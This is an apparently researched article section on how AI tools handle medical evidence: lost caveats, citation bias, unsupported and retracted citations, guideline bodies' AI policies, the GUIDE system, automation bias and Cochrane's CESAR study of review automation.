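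Suppose that each writer who retells a finding keeps its caveat with a probability of 0.8. The caveat then survives two retellings with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and four with a probability of 0.8⁴ = 0.41. (The 0.8 is only an example and doesn't come from the misquotation studies.)

A strong finding has no such caveat to lose, so repetition makes weak findings look more like strong ones. On the yardstick from the first section, a strong finding scores 4, and a weak one scores 2 with its "may" and 4 without it. The caveat has a 0.41 chance of surviving four retellings, after which the weak finding scores 0.41 × 2 + 0.59 × 4 = 3.18 on average. Four fairly careful writers in a row can therefore shrink the gap between the two findings by more than half, from 2 points to 0.82, which is a slope of 0.41, the same as the caveat's chance of survival.

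This calculation assumes independence, meaning that every writer has the same chance of keeping the caveat whatever happened earlier in the chain. It also assumes that each one reads only the version before. A writer who returns to the original paper can restore a caveat that everyone since has dropped. If a share q of writers do that, the probability that the caveat is present after n retellings is:

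s(n) = 0.8 × [q + (1 − q) × s(n − 1)], starting from s(0) = 1

| Writers who return to the original | After 1 retelling | After 2 | After 4 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Half | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| All | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Even if only half of the writers go back to the source, the losses soon stop.

The losses can also fail to be independent because some caveats are easier to drop than others. If half of the caveats always survive and each of the others has a 0.6 probability of surviving each retelling, then on average 80% survive the first retelling and 56% survive four. Writers who all rely on the same few reviews also lose the same caveats, as happened with the myositis claim.

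AI could change how likely it is that each retelling keeps a caveat, how many times a finding is retold, and how often anyone returns to the source. Earlier sections addressed the first effect by describing how often models broaden a claim in a single summary.

### Which papers AI cites

Several studies have found that LLMs tend to select papers that are already well known. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) describes large experiments by Algaba and colleagues in which models generated reference lists that were strongly skewed towards highly cited papers. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) is a partial exception because the papers that models recommended had fewer citations than the field's actual key literature, though models were still more likely to recommend more-cited papers than less-cited ones.

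Favouring much-cited papers can do harm when citation counts don't reflect quality. They didn't in the myositis literature, where a tool with this preference would have selected the four supportive experiments and left out the six critical ones.

Models also cite less critically than people do. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed nearly 64,000 sentences with citations from 1,746 papers on language processing and had six models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, fill each gap with a new sentence and real references. People had disagreed with the cited work, or contrasted it with their own, in 19% of cases, compared with 11% to 17% for the models. The models also endorsed more heavily cited papers, with up to 4.5 times as many citations as the papers people endorsed.

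This test gave the models the paper's title, the section heading and the sentences on either side of the gap, which often didn't show what the authors had meant to criticize. That may be why only 35% to 51% of the critical sentences stayed critical. But it doesn't explain why the models turned 12.5% to 31% of critical sentences into supportive ones and only 4% to 8% of supportive sentences into critical ones, when people had written about equal numbers of each. Giving GPT-5.1 live web search made almost no difference.

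The models did better than people in one respect. People cited themselves or their direct collaborators 7% to 10% of the time, while no model did so more than 1.6% of the time. Literature written with AI's help might therefore depend less on research groups' reviews of their own work.

When AI models choose citations, which papers get cited might depend more on the models' shared preferences. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic lists of 30 real papers on a machine learning technique and asked them to write short texts citing at most ten. The lists had invented authors, random dates and no citation counts. The tenth of the papers cited most often in these texts still received 23% to 30% of the citations, compared with 15.6% if the models had chosen at random. The models largely agreed on their favourites,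 which tended to cover core methods rather than applications.

Eight experts who chose from the same lists showed no detectable shared preference. This doesn't show that their choices were better, since one expert did 41 of the 53 tasks and near-random choices may only mean that most of the papers were acceptable. Alemohammad and colleagues did not examine whether the favoured papers had stronger evidence. But their results suggest that a second chatbot from another company is a less independent source than it seems, since even the best mixture of models removed less than half of the excess concentration.

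### Whether the citations support the text

Readers can recover a lost caveat by checking the reference, but only if it leads to a source for the sentence it follows. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models search the web and write reports on general research questions. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic. But another LLM compared each page with the sentence citing it and judged that the page supported the sentence only 39% to 77% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both just under 50%.

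More searching made the citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported sentences fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

These models' much higher failure rates are not directly comparable to the 17% of sources that human authors misquoted. The judging model counted a sentence as a failure if it could not determine whether the page supported it. The test also applied a reference at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, some of which the reference may not have been meant to cover. The questions were not specifically medical, so the rate for clinical evidence could be higher or lower.

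Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, examined three open-source research systems to find where errors begin. In each system, one AI agent summarizes web pages, another turns the summaries into notes, and an "orchestrator" turns the notes into a report. A finding can therefore be retold three or four times before a person reads it. Of the sentences that needed a citation, 58.7% had one that supported them in Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% in MS-Agent and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit.

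In AI-Q, errors appeared in only 3.8% of extracts from a single page, but in 62% of sentences in summaries of several pages and 71% of sentences in the notes. Of the errors in the notes, 79% were statements that the agent's own material did not support. Missing or incomplete references made up about 70% of the orchestrator's errors in AI-Q and nearly all of them in MS-Agent. Some of MS-Agent's references pointed to the system's internal notes, which readers could not look up. The errors in TrajectoryKit's reports were more serious, because 95% of the errors were unsupported content, often a precise statistic that the cited page did not contain. TrajectoryKit runs on a small model, so its results are a poor guide to what the strongest models do.

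Hirsch and colleagues then replaced the notes that AI-Q's orchestrator read with extracts from the original pages. On a set of 50 questions, the share of supported sentences rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. Adding a one-sentence instruction not to use uncited information worked equally well. The gains are not much larger than the margins of error. Still, using extracts is similar to a reader going back to the original paper, and it helped, as we would expect from the arithmetic.

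Neither study counted caveats. A checker might well accept "footbaths help older people sleep" based on an abstract that contains "may help". If so, the true rate of distortion is higher than these figures.

### Retracted papers

A retraction is the strongest caveat a paper can have, because the journal has withdrawn it. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles and asked whether each had been retracted. The models ran offline, and all the retractions were old enough to have been in their training data. GPT-OSS 120B missed 82% of them, Gemma 3 27B 84% and DeepSeek R1 88%. When asked about sound articles, the models wrongly said they had been retracted in about 0.1% of answers.

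The models could not make up for this by finding the flaws themselves. When Thelwall asked Gemma 3 whether published articles contained clear methodological errors, it answered yes for at least 97% of the articles in each of eight journals.

Thelwall points out that versions with web access can simply look up whether a paper has been retracted. Whether they do so depends on the tool:

- In June 2025 MIT Technology Review asked four research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers. Consensus used 18 of the papers in its answers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, all without a warning, according to the article's text in the AI Incident Database. Consensus has since added retraction data.
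- The blogger aarontay, in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, tried eight tools on one well-known retracted paper. Some of them flagged the retraction, including the web-based "deep research" modes.
- *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* covers nine free tools and 15 retracted papers. ChatGPT 5 did best, with fully correct answers on eight papers. Consensus, SciSpace and ScienceOS had none.

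In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, researchers asked chatbots 93 questions, each based on a retracted stem cell paper. ChatGPT-4o's answers drew on retracted work 74 times, Grok 3's 53 times and DeepSeek's once. ChatGPT was also the best at identifying which paper a question was about, so DeepSeek may have used so little retracted work mainly because it failed to find the papers, rather than because it screened them out.

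A retraction should be the easiest lost caveat to restore, because it is a yes-or-no fact in a public record, and a program can look up every reference before the user sees the answer. No such record exists for small samples or unblinded outcomes.

### AI-written reviews as sources for later ones

Many people worry about a loop in which AI tools write reviews, later tools summarize those reviews, and a caveat that disappears once never comes back. Parts of this loop already exist. AI tools use reviews as sources, as OpenEvidence did in the test described earlier, and AI errors such as fake references reach the published literature. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that Columbia University researchers verified 97.1 million references and found 4,046 that were probably fake. The rate rose 12-fold from 2023 to 2025, but the total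 amounts to only about one reference in 24,000.

Alemohammad and colleagues modelled a more extreme version of the loop. They ran their citation experiment for 12 rounds with eight models, adding the 120 texts from each round to the pool for the next. By the last round, real papers made up only 8% of the pool and received 15.6% of citations, down from 100%. Their share fell because the design added new texts every round, and the models' preference for real papers slowed the fall. The models cited a real paper 63% of the time when it was on the list, compared with 28% to 40% for AI-written ones. The experiment did not track whether any claim became stronger as it passed from one text to the next.

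People fear that drift most, and it seems nobody has measured it over several generations of AI-written reviews. It is plausible, because people produced something similar in the myositis literature with four reviews and no AI. Systematic reviews are partly protected because their inclusion criteria usually admit only original studies, so each new team has to go back to the source. A research agent that accepts any web page lacks this protection, and its users are in the first row of the table above.

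### Checking every citation

The same technology can also check citations, which people rarely do thoroughly. *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications* notes that misquotations are hard for people to detect, and a reviewer with 60 references to check would need to open 60 papers. The Columbia team's system scanned 2.5 million papers, but it verified only that references exist, which is easier than judging whether a source supports a sentence.

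Automatic checkers are moderately good at this. Hirsch and colleagues built one on GPT-5 mini that gave each of 50 sentences one of six verdicts. It agreed with human annotators on 76% of them (kappa 0.62), which isn't much worse than the agreement between two people working separately (kappa 0.71). Onweller and colleagues cite an older benchmark on which a specially trained GPT-3.5 scored about 80% at deciding whether a source supported a claim.

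A checker of that quality would already be useful. Suppose it catches 80% of wrong citations and passes 80% of correct ones, and that 169 of every 1,000 citations are wrong, as in the medical literature. It will flag 135 wrong citations and 166 correct ones. More than half of its warnings will be false, but an editor will have 301 citations to check instead of 1,000. If the editor corrects every real error among those 301, the error rate will fall from 16.9% to 3.4%. In *Quotation Inaccuracy in Medicine*, Baethge and Jergas consider AI's effect on misquotation uncertain and expect that human effort will remain important. The example supports their second point, because the false warnings would do damage without an editor to review them.

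To catch lost caveats, the checker would do better to test whether a sentence keeps the source's limits, because testing whether the source supports the sentence is too loose. It would also need the full text, which is often behind a paywall.

No check of this kind can find citation bias, because papers that an author ignored leave no citation to check. A review of the myositis claim could mislead even if every reference in it were accurate. Finding the ignored papers takes a fresh search and a map like Greenberg's, for which he classified hundreds of citations as supportive, neutral or critical. An LLM could now do much of that sorting. The LLM that Liu and colleagues used for a similar task agreed fairly well with the majority of three human annotators (kappa 0.60), which is probably good enough for a first draft that an expert then corrects.

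## AI in clinical guidelines and the safeguards on its use

Many doctors never read systematic reviews and instead follow clinical guidelines, in which a panel of specialists, methodologists and patients has turned the evidence into advice. The panel works mostly from tables that a review team prepared, so it inherits any mistakes that the team or its software made in finding, appraising or combining the studies.

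### From a certainty rating to a recommendation

A panel that uses GRADE decides whether to recommend for or against a treatment, and whether the recommendation is strong or conditional. A strong recommendation implies that nearly all well-informed patients would want to follow it, while a conditional one implies that most would but many could reasonably choose otherwise.

Guidelines should word strong and weak recommendations differently. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidance for England's health service, tells doctors to "offer" a treatment when the recommendation is strong and to "consider" it when the recommendation is weaker. *The Guideline Language and Format Instrument (GLAFI)* advises guideline writers to choose verbs in this way, and to mark both the strength of a recommendation and the quality of the evidence with a consistent set of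 letters, numbers or symbols.

In the invented falls example, the panel would see 45 fewer falls per 1,000 people, with moderate certainty that the tablet has some benefit and low certainty that the benefit is worthwhile. If the tablet also made some people dizzy, and many patients already took more pills than they would like, the panel would probably recommend it conditionally and leave doctors to discuss it with each patient. If the evidence were high-certainty and the harms trivial, the panel might make a strong recommendation. Under GRADE, panels should make strong recommendations on low-certainty evidence only in exceptional cases, such as a life-threatening illness with no other treatment.

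Now suppose an AI tool had made one of these mistakes earlier on:

- It recorded 450 prevented falls per 1,000 people instead of 45. Somebody on the panel would almost certainly notice, because only 300 people in 1,000 fall without the tablet.
- It gave a low risk of bias to the four trials that lost a quarter of their participants. The table would then show high certainty, and nothing in it would look odd. A panel member who knew the trials might object.
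- It missed a large trial that found no effect. The table would contain no trace of that trial, so the panel could learn of it only from a member who remembered it or from an outsider who commented on the draft.

A guideline panel will probably catch most implausible numbers, but it is much less likely to catch a plausible evidence rating that is one level too high. That mistake can turn a conditional recommendation into a strong one.

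### What guideline organizations allow

NICE's *Our position on the use of AI in evidence generation and reporting* applies to the organizations that send it evidence, such as drug manufacturers and outside assessment groups. These organizations may use AI to support people but not replace them. They must declare its use, explain why they chose it, report what people contributed and take responsibility for the result. If a more common and explainable method would be robust enough, they should present that first. NICE considers it especially risky to use AI to estimate how well treatments work, and expects submitters to check such estimates against other methods.

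NICE aims to halve the staff time per piece of guidance by 2030, according to its 2026/27 plan, *Unlocking Growth by Enabling Safe AI Innovation*. But its work on AI literature reviews is still at an early stage. In 2026/27 it plans to draft a proposal for testing such tools, and even that depends on copyright approval.

*Guidance and plans for AI at NICE*, a February 2026 talk by Sonabend-Friend, described how NICE runs its in-house experiments. Staff split the data, tune the model on one part, test it on the other against measures they chose beforehand, and compare the results with human work. The talk also listed longer-term ideas, including software that simulates a guideline committee and AI agents that carry out a whole systematic review without human intervention. NICE would have trouble reconciling those agents with the rule it sets for everyone else.

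Cochrane shares its policy on AI with three other review organizations, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Review authors may use AI if they can show that it doesn't undermine the trustworthiness of the review (Flemyng, 2025). They should declare any AI that makes or suggests a judgement, whether about a study's eligibility, its risk of bias or the certainty of the evidence. All Cochrane reviews now have a subheading for this declaration (Cochrane, 2026).

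The Guidelines International Network (GIN), an association of guideline developers, has adopted eight principles for using AI: transparency, preplanning, additionality, credibility, ethics, accountability, compliance and evaluation. Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines International Network*, explain that the principles are general and don't give instructions for particular tools. More practical advice may follow, since GIN's *About the Artificial Intelligence Working Group* announces an AI extension to the checklist that many guideline developers use.

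The World Health Organization (WHO) seems to have no published rule on AI in its own guidelines. Its *Guidance on using Artificial Intelligence in the workplace* (2025) covers staff and contractors in general, and its *Artificial intelligence and evidence-informed policy* (2026) is a discussion paper.

These policies make people responsible for what AI produces, but none of them sets a level of accuracy that a tool must reach.

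### Two agents and an expert

*GUIDE*, an October 2026 paper from an eye hospital in Guangzhou, describes a system that covers the whole path from a clinical question to a draft recommendation. An AI agent breaks the question down into patients, treatments, comparisons and outcomes, and an expert corrects the result. Two agents built on different LLMs then search for studies separately. Screening, data extraction and GRADE ratings also run twice in parallel. A simple program compares the two outputs and calls in an expert when they differ, though experts can also step in unprompted. A group of agents then drafts a recommendation, and a human panel makes the final decision.

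The developers tested GUIDE on 12 questions from NICE's eye guidelines, each with the help of a specialist who had more than ten years' experience. A question took 162 minutes on average, including 47 minutes of the specialist's time. They then calculated what a single agent, based on GPT-4.1, would have achieved without the second agent, the comparison program or the expert:

| Measure | Full system | One agent alone |
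|---|---|---|
| Eligible studies found | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Included studies that were eligible | 84.6% | 66.1% |
| Data items extracted correctly | 98.0% | 85.3% |
| Risk-of-bias ratings that matched NICE's | 82.8% | 69.5% |
| Overall certainty ratings that matched NICE's | 86.1% | 68.8% |
| Recommendations fully consistent with NICE's | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 |

The single agent often judged trials too favorably. For example, if a paper contained the word "sealed", the agent tended to conclude that the researchers had properly concealed the treatment assignments, even when the paper lacked the other necessary details. The experts took the missing details as a possible sign of bias.

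The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the experts, because the developers removed the experts and the second agent together. The specialists may already have known some of NICE's conclusions. Each step in the benchmark started from NICE's materials, so a mistake in one step couldn't affect the next.

A further test dealt with some of these problems by using six questions from guidelines published after the model's training data ended and by building each step on the output of the one before. GUIDE found 87.8% of the eligible studies, and its recommendations pointed in the same direction as NICE's on all six questions. But agreement on direction doesn't show that the recommendations had the right strength.

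### When both agents make the same mistake

Sending disagreements to an expert helps only if the two agents make different mistakes. Suppose each agent gets 20% of yes-or-no judgements wrong, and experts settle every disagreement correctly. If the agents' errors are independent, both are wrong 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, and only those errors go uncorrected. If the agents always make the same errors, they never disagree, and all 20% go uncorrected.

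When the developers used GUIDE to update a real guideline on cataract surgery, its two agents differed on 6 of 291 GRADE judgements, or about 2%. In the earlier benchmark, 14% of the overall certainty ratings still differed from NICE's after the experts' input. These are different tests, and NICE's ratings may sometimes be wrong, but the two figures suggest that when GUIDE departs from a human rating, both agents usually do, so nothing prompts an expert to check.

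The comparison program also failed to flag missing values during data extraction, though it flagged values that didn't match. In the eye guidelines, all the remaining extraction errors were missing numbers, which made up 2% of the data items. On 20 questions from cardiology, endocrinology, gastroenterology and respiratory medicine, 18.9% of items were missing. The developers describe performance as stable across specialties, which is fair for most steps but not for data extraction.

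People make extraction errors too. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) cites research suggesting that about 15% of data items in systematic reviews contain errors. Most are minor, such as rounding mistakes, but a missing result may remove a trial from the analysis of that outcome.

### The cataract guideline

The cataract update is the most realistic test of GUIDE. In 2017 NICE recommended against offering multifocal lenses, which let patients see both near and far after surgery. One group updated this advice with GUIDE and another updated it entirely by hand. Both concluded that doctors should now consider these lenses.

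The group using GUIDE included 27 studies and finished in 192 minutes, including 65 minutes of expert work. The other group included 25 studies and took 23 days. Its members spent 138 hours on screening, extraction and appraisal before an eight-member committee met for three days. Even if the experts using GUIDE had needed ten times as long, the time saved would still have been large.

Fifteen outside eye specialists then rated the recommendations from 1 to 5 without knowing where they came from. The GUIDE version averaged 3.73, the human version 3.87 and NICE's original 1.53. With so few raters, the study could easily have missed a half-point difference between the GUIDE and human versions. The specialists judged only the recommendations, not the appraisals behind them.

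The experts made at least two important corrections to GUIDE's work. They limited the first search to randomized trials and systematic reviews, which cut the results from 9,740 records to 1,111, and they had to add costs to the list of outcomes. Every included study had a serious risk of bias, so the update is a weak test of whether GUIDE can tell good trials from bad ones.

The simulated committee seems the weakest part of the design. It combined the two human specialists with an AI chair, AI clinicians, an AI commissioner of health services and a "virtual patient". Patients' values can determine whether a recommendation should be strong or conditional, and a language model's output is only a guess at those values.

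### Answers without a panel

Some doctors now ask a tool such as OpenEvidence, which searches the medical literature and writes an answer with references. No guideline panel has examined the evidence for that answer. If the tool summarized the falls trials as "the tablet reduces falls by 15%", the doctor would have to find out about the dropouts and decide whether 45 fewer falls per 1,000 people justified a daily pill. The doctor may have a few minutes between patients for questions that a guideline panel spends days on.

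In the SciConBench test described earlier, about half of OpenEvidence's conclusions contradicted the relevant Cochrane review at some point, even though the tool could read the reviews. But the test did not measure how often its answers gave doctors the certainty of the evidence or the type of study behind a claim, such as a randomized trial or a case series.

Rigorous studies of medical question answering are rare. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, found 835 publications on the subject from January 2023 to June 2026. Only nine used a randomized, controlled or prospective design.

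Researchers could test OpenEvidence and its competitors for flattening by asking them questions from Cochrane reviews with known certainty ratings and having raters score how strongly each answer presents its finding. The slope described in the first section would then show how much of the difference in certainty reaches the doctor. Researchers could also count how many answers name the study design.

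Answer tools could also pass on a panel's judgement instead of making their own. NICE plans to publish its guidance in a computer-readable form and to supply it through content partnerships. A tool that quoted the recommendation word for word would preserve the difference between "offer" and "consider".

### Labelling the evidence by tier

Another safeguard is to label the evidence before the model reads it. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering*, tried this in August 2026 with Chinese diabetes guidelines. LLMs broke the guidelines down into short statements that link two things, such as "metformin treats type 2 diabetes". Each statement t then received a quality score:

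Q(t) = λ × SchemaConf(t) + (1 − λ) × EvidScore(t)

SchemaConf measures whether a statement has a valid form. "Type 2 diabetes treats metformin" would score badly because diseases don't treat drugs. EvidScore depends on whether several models extracted the same statement, whether the guideline passage supports it, and whether a person has verified it. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two scores. If λ is 0.5, a statement with a SchemaConf of 1 and an EvidScore of 0.6 gets a combined score of 0.8.

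The scores divide the statements into three tiers: core, extended and exploratory. When someone asks a question, the system favours high-scoring statements in its search and shows the model which tier each one belongs to. The prompt encourages the model to rely on the higher tiers and to be cautious when support is limited.

Using the scores in this way reduced omissions of required knowledge from 16.3% to 5.3% and conflicting outputs from 16.3% to 2.7%. Clinicians who didn't know which version they were reading rated the full system 4.68 out of 5, compared with 4.21 for a model without retrieval. The scores themselves are only moderately accurate. They ranked a good statement above a bad one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, when tested on guideline versions and models that weren't used to develop them.

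These results are encouraging, but the tiers measure how reliably the software extracted a statement from the guideline, not how good the underlying research is. A doctor who took "core" to mean "well proven" would be badly misled, because a recommendation that rests only on expert opinion can be "core" if the models copied it correctly. Even a recommendation backed by ten large trials can be "exploratory" if the models garbled it.

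The same method might work with labels that do reflect certainty. Many guidelines print a certainty grade beside each recommendation, so developers could give the model the grade along with the recommendation. They would then need to test whether the answers sounded less certain when the grade was lower. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that a model can use labels, but it might use certainty grades less well.

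### The RAISE recommendations

Cochrane advises authors to follow RAISE (Responsible use of AI in Evidence Synthesis), a set of recommendations for reviewers, tool developers and others. The fourth version came out in March 2026. It sorts uses of AI into five categories, which Cochrane reproduces:

- acceptable for use, as long as authors account for any limitations
- acceptable if a person checks the output, which usually means reading all of it
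- acceptable if the authors test the tool within their own review and find it adequate
- suitable only for exploring ideas or supplementing established methods
- not acceptable

Research agents such as Elicit and Undermind are acceptable for getting a sense of the literature early on, but not for the formal search. That fits the test results described earlier, in which agents missed many eligible studies. For risk of bias and certainty ratings, LLMs should supplement human checking, and authors should test them within the review, according to Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*. (Nested Knowledge sells review software, so its summary is not a neutral source.)

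RAISE also includes a framework for deciding whether a tool is ready for use. Cochrane's *A framework for selecting and using AI tools* lists the framework's five topics: the tool's purpose, where its training and test data came from, how well it performs, whether the intended users can use it, and how open its developers are about it.

The advice in RAISE is sensible, but following it may not make reviews more accurate. A direct test would compare errors in reviews that followed RAISE with those in similar reviews that didn't. Cochrane presents RAISE as guidance and has not reported such a comparison.

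Cochrane used RAISE to choose tools for one of its own studies. It reports that developers submitted 48 proposals, of which 18 passed an initial screening and nine went to an advisory group. The group removed two because their developers had published no evaluations. Cochrane also excluded agents that carry out several tasks without any human oversight. Developers supplied the information that Cochrane assessed, so the process couldn't establish that the remaining tools work.

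### Human checking and over-trust

Nearly all these rules rely on people to catch the AI's mistakes. But people who use an automated system often accept its suggestions without checking them properly, a tendency called automation bias. This bias gets worse as people trust the system more, and they come to trust a tool a lot when it is usually right.

Two of the experiments described earlier show signs of automation bias. Clinicians who checked TRoB-1 let some overly lenient ratings stand, and people who saw step-by-step confidence scores did fewer searches of their own. Neither experiment was designed to measure automation bias in systematic reviewers, so they don't show how large the problem is.

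The damage from trusting a tool too much also depends on how accurate the tool is. Suppose a person extracting data makes 15 errors in 100 items, and a careful colleague catches 80% of them, leaving three. If a tool makes two errors in 100 items and an overly trusting checker catches only 30% of them, an average of 1.4 remain, so the data are better despite the weaker check.

GUIDE's single agent disagreed with NICE on about 30% of risk-of-bias ratings. If we count all of these disagreements as errors and the same trusting checker catches 30% of them, 21 of every 100 ratings will still be wrong. Trusting the AI too much therefore does the most harm in appraisal, where reviewers separate strong studies from weak ones.

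Reviewers could reduce the problem by rating a sample of the trials before they see the AI's suggestions. The tool couldn't influence those ratings, and comparing them with its suggestions would show how often it is wrong. Reviewers could also plant a few known errors among the suggestions and count how many the checkers find. Both methods take time, but they produce a measured error rate instead of a general assurance that a human was involved.

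Flemyng (2026), in *What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools*, encourages reviewers to be "critically cautious" and ready to decide against using a tool. But reviewers can only decide well if they know how the tool performs. Tahmasebi and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of 253 systematic reviewers, technology assessors and guideline developers, in which 89% had used an automation tool. Respondents had often abandoned tools, and the biggest barrier was not knowing enough about how well a given tool worked.

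### How good is the research on AI review tools?

Many studies have tested LLMs on systematic review tasks, but most leave out details that reviewers would need to judge the results. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues examined 229 of these studies, published by December 2025, in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*. The team includes developers of otto-SR and GRADErater, so the criticism comes partly from people who build such tools.

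The studies contained 440 tests. Lai and colleagues scored how completely the studies reported their methods, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.52 overall, but only 0.30 for model details and 0.12 for protocol information. A Cochrane review without a protocol would not be acceptable, for the reasons given in the first section.

The most serious gap is that in all but one of the tests (99.8%), the researchers did not report setting aside a test set before they started adjusting prompts. Researchers usually try several prompts and keep the best one. If they choose it on the same studies that they use to report accuracy, the accuracy they report will be too high.

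The effect can be large. Suppose researchers try ten prompts, each with a true sensitivity of 90%, on a review with 50 eligible studies. If the prompts' errors are unrelated, the best of the ten will by chance find about 48 of the studies on average, and the researchers will report a sensitivity of 96%. The prompt will still miss one eligible study in ten on a new review. The inflation would probably be smaller in practice, because different prompts tend to miss the same difficult studies.

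Some of the researchers may have set aside test data without reporting it. Lai and colleagues judged the risk to be low in 61% of their assessments of the studies' methods, so the studies are not uniformly bad.

The researchers described their results fairly carefully. In 65% of the tests, they claimed that the LLM did better than what they compared it with. In 48%, they claimed that it was ready for practical use, but nearly always with qualifications. About a third of all their claims were strongly worded. A summary that dropped the qualifications would make these tools look much better established than they are.

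The research also ages quickly. Bin Tareaf and colleagues looked at 11,628 publications on LLMs in medicine and measured the time from the release of the newest model each study named to the study's publication. The average rose from about four months in early 2023 to eighteen months in the second quarter of 2026. New models are released so often that results from an eighteen-month-old model may be a poor guide to current ones.

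Randomized trials were further behind than most other studies. The median trial tested a model that was 21 months old, compared with three months for the median preprint. Among the trials that named a model, 62% tested one from a discontinued family, and only half specified the version. The time it takes to run a trial does not seem to be the main cause of the delay. Trials of model families still under development were no further behind than other studies of such models, though there were only 22 such trials.

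Evidence hierarchies are hard to apply to AI because the studies at the top are often about models that nobody uses any more, while the studies of current models are mostly quick comparisons without safeguards. GRADE can handle this because it treats evidence about a different intervention as indirect. A rater following its reasoning would probably lower the certainty once for risk of bias and once for indirectness, leaving low-certainty evidence for the claim that today's AI tools are reliable enough for systematic reviews. That rating would not mean that the tools are bad, and newer models may well do better than the published results.

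### The CESAR study

Cochrane is trying to produce stronger evidence with a study described in Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues' *Cochrane evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)* (2026). CESAR's design comes from the platform trials that tested Covid treatments. Those trials compared several drugs with one shared control group, dropped drugs that weren't working and added new ones without starting again. CESAR applies the same idea to software, so researchers can replace an outdated tool while the study is running.

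The study takes place within 10 to 15 real updates of Cochrane reviews. Researchers assign each update one of two commercial tools, Laser AI or Nested Knowledge, using block randomization to balance the number of updates per tool. People also do the work in the usual way, as the control. The tasks are abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction, each done by AI alone and by AI with human help.

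Gartlehner's *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* says researchers will stop testing a screening tool if its sensitivity is below 80%, or if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is below 95%. The second criterion is more lenient when there are few eligible studies to test the tool on, because the interval is wider. For example, a tool that found 180 of 200 eligible studies would have a sensitivity of 90%, with an interval of about 85% to 94%, so testing would stop. A tool that found 18 of 20 would have the same sensitivity, but its interval would reach about 98%, so testing would continue.

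In data extraction, a tool must find at least 90% of the data items, and major errors must not exceed 3%. A major error is one that could lead to a wrong conclusion if left uncorrected. The researchers will also run each fully automated task ten times in one day to see whether the results change.

The limits come partly from a survey of what people in the field expect because, as Gartlehner acknowledges in *What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative?*, there is no agreement on what counts as good enough. A tool could meet those expectations and still miss a crucial trial, so the most valuable part of CESAR is probably its analysis of errors. The researchers will trace how each error affects the meta-analysis and the certainty rating, which Gartlehner says nobody has measured before.

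CESAR is limited by its small sample of fifteen reviews, which the researchers did not choose at random, and its statistical analysis will be exploratory. There is also a possible conflict of interest, because RTI International, one of the two institutions where Gartlehner works, has owned shares in Nested Knowledge since 2024. Gartlehner declares the investment and has no personal financial ties to either company.

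In September 2026 Cochrane expected results from CESAR later that year, but none seem to have appeared by early December. The results will cover only finding studies and extracting data. CESAR does not yet test whether AI can judge risk of bias or rate the certainty of evidence, although its design would allow researchers to add those tasks.
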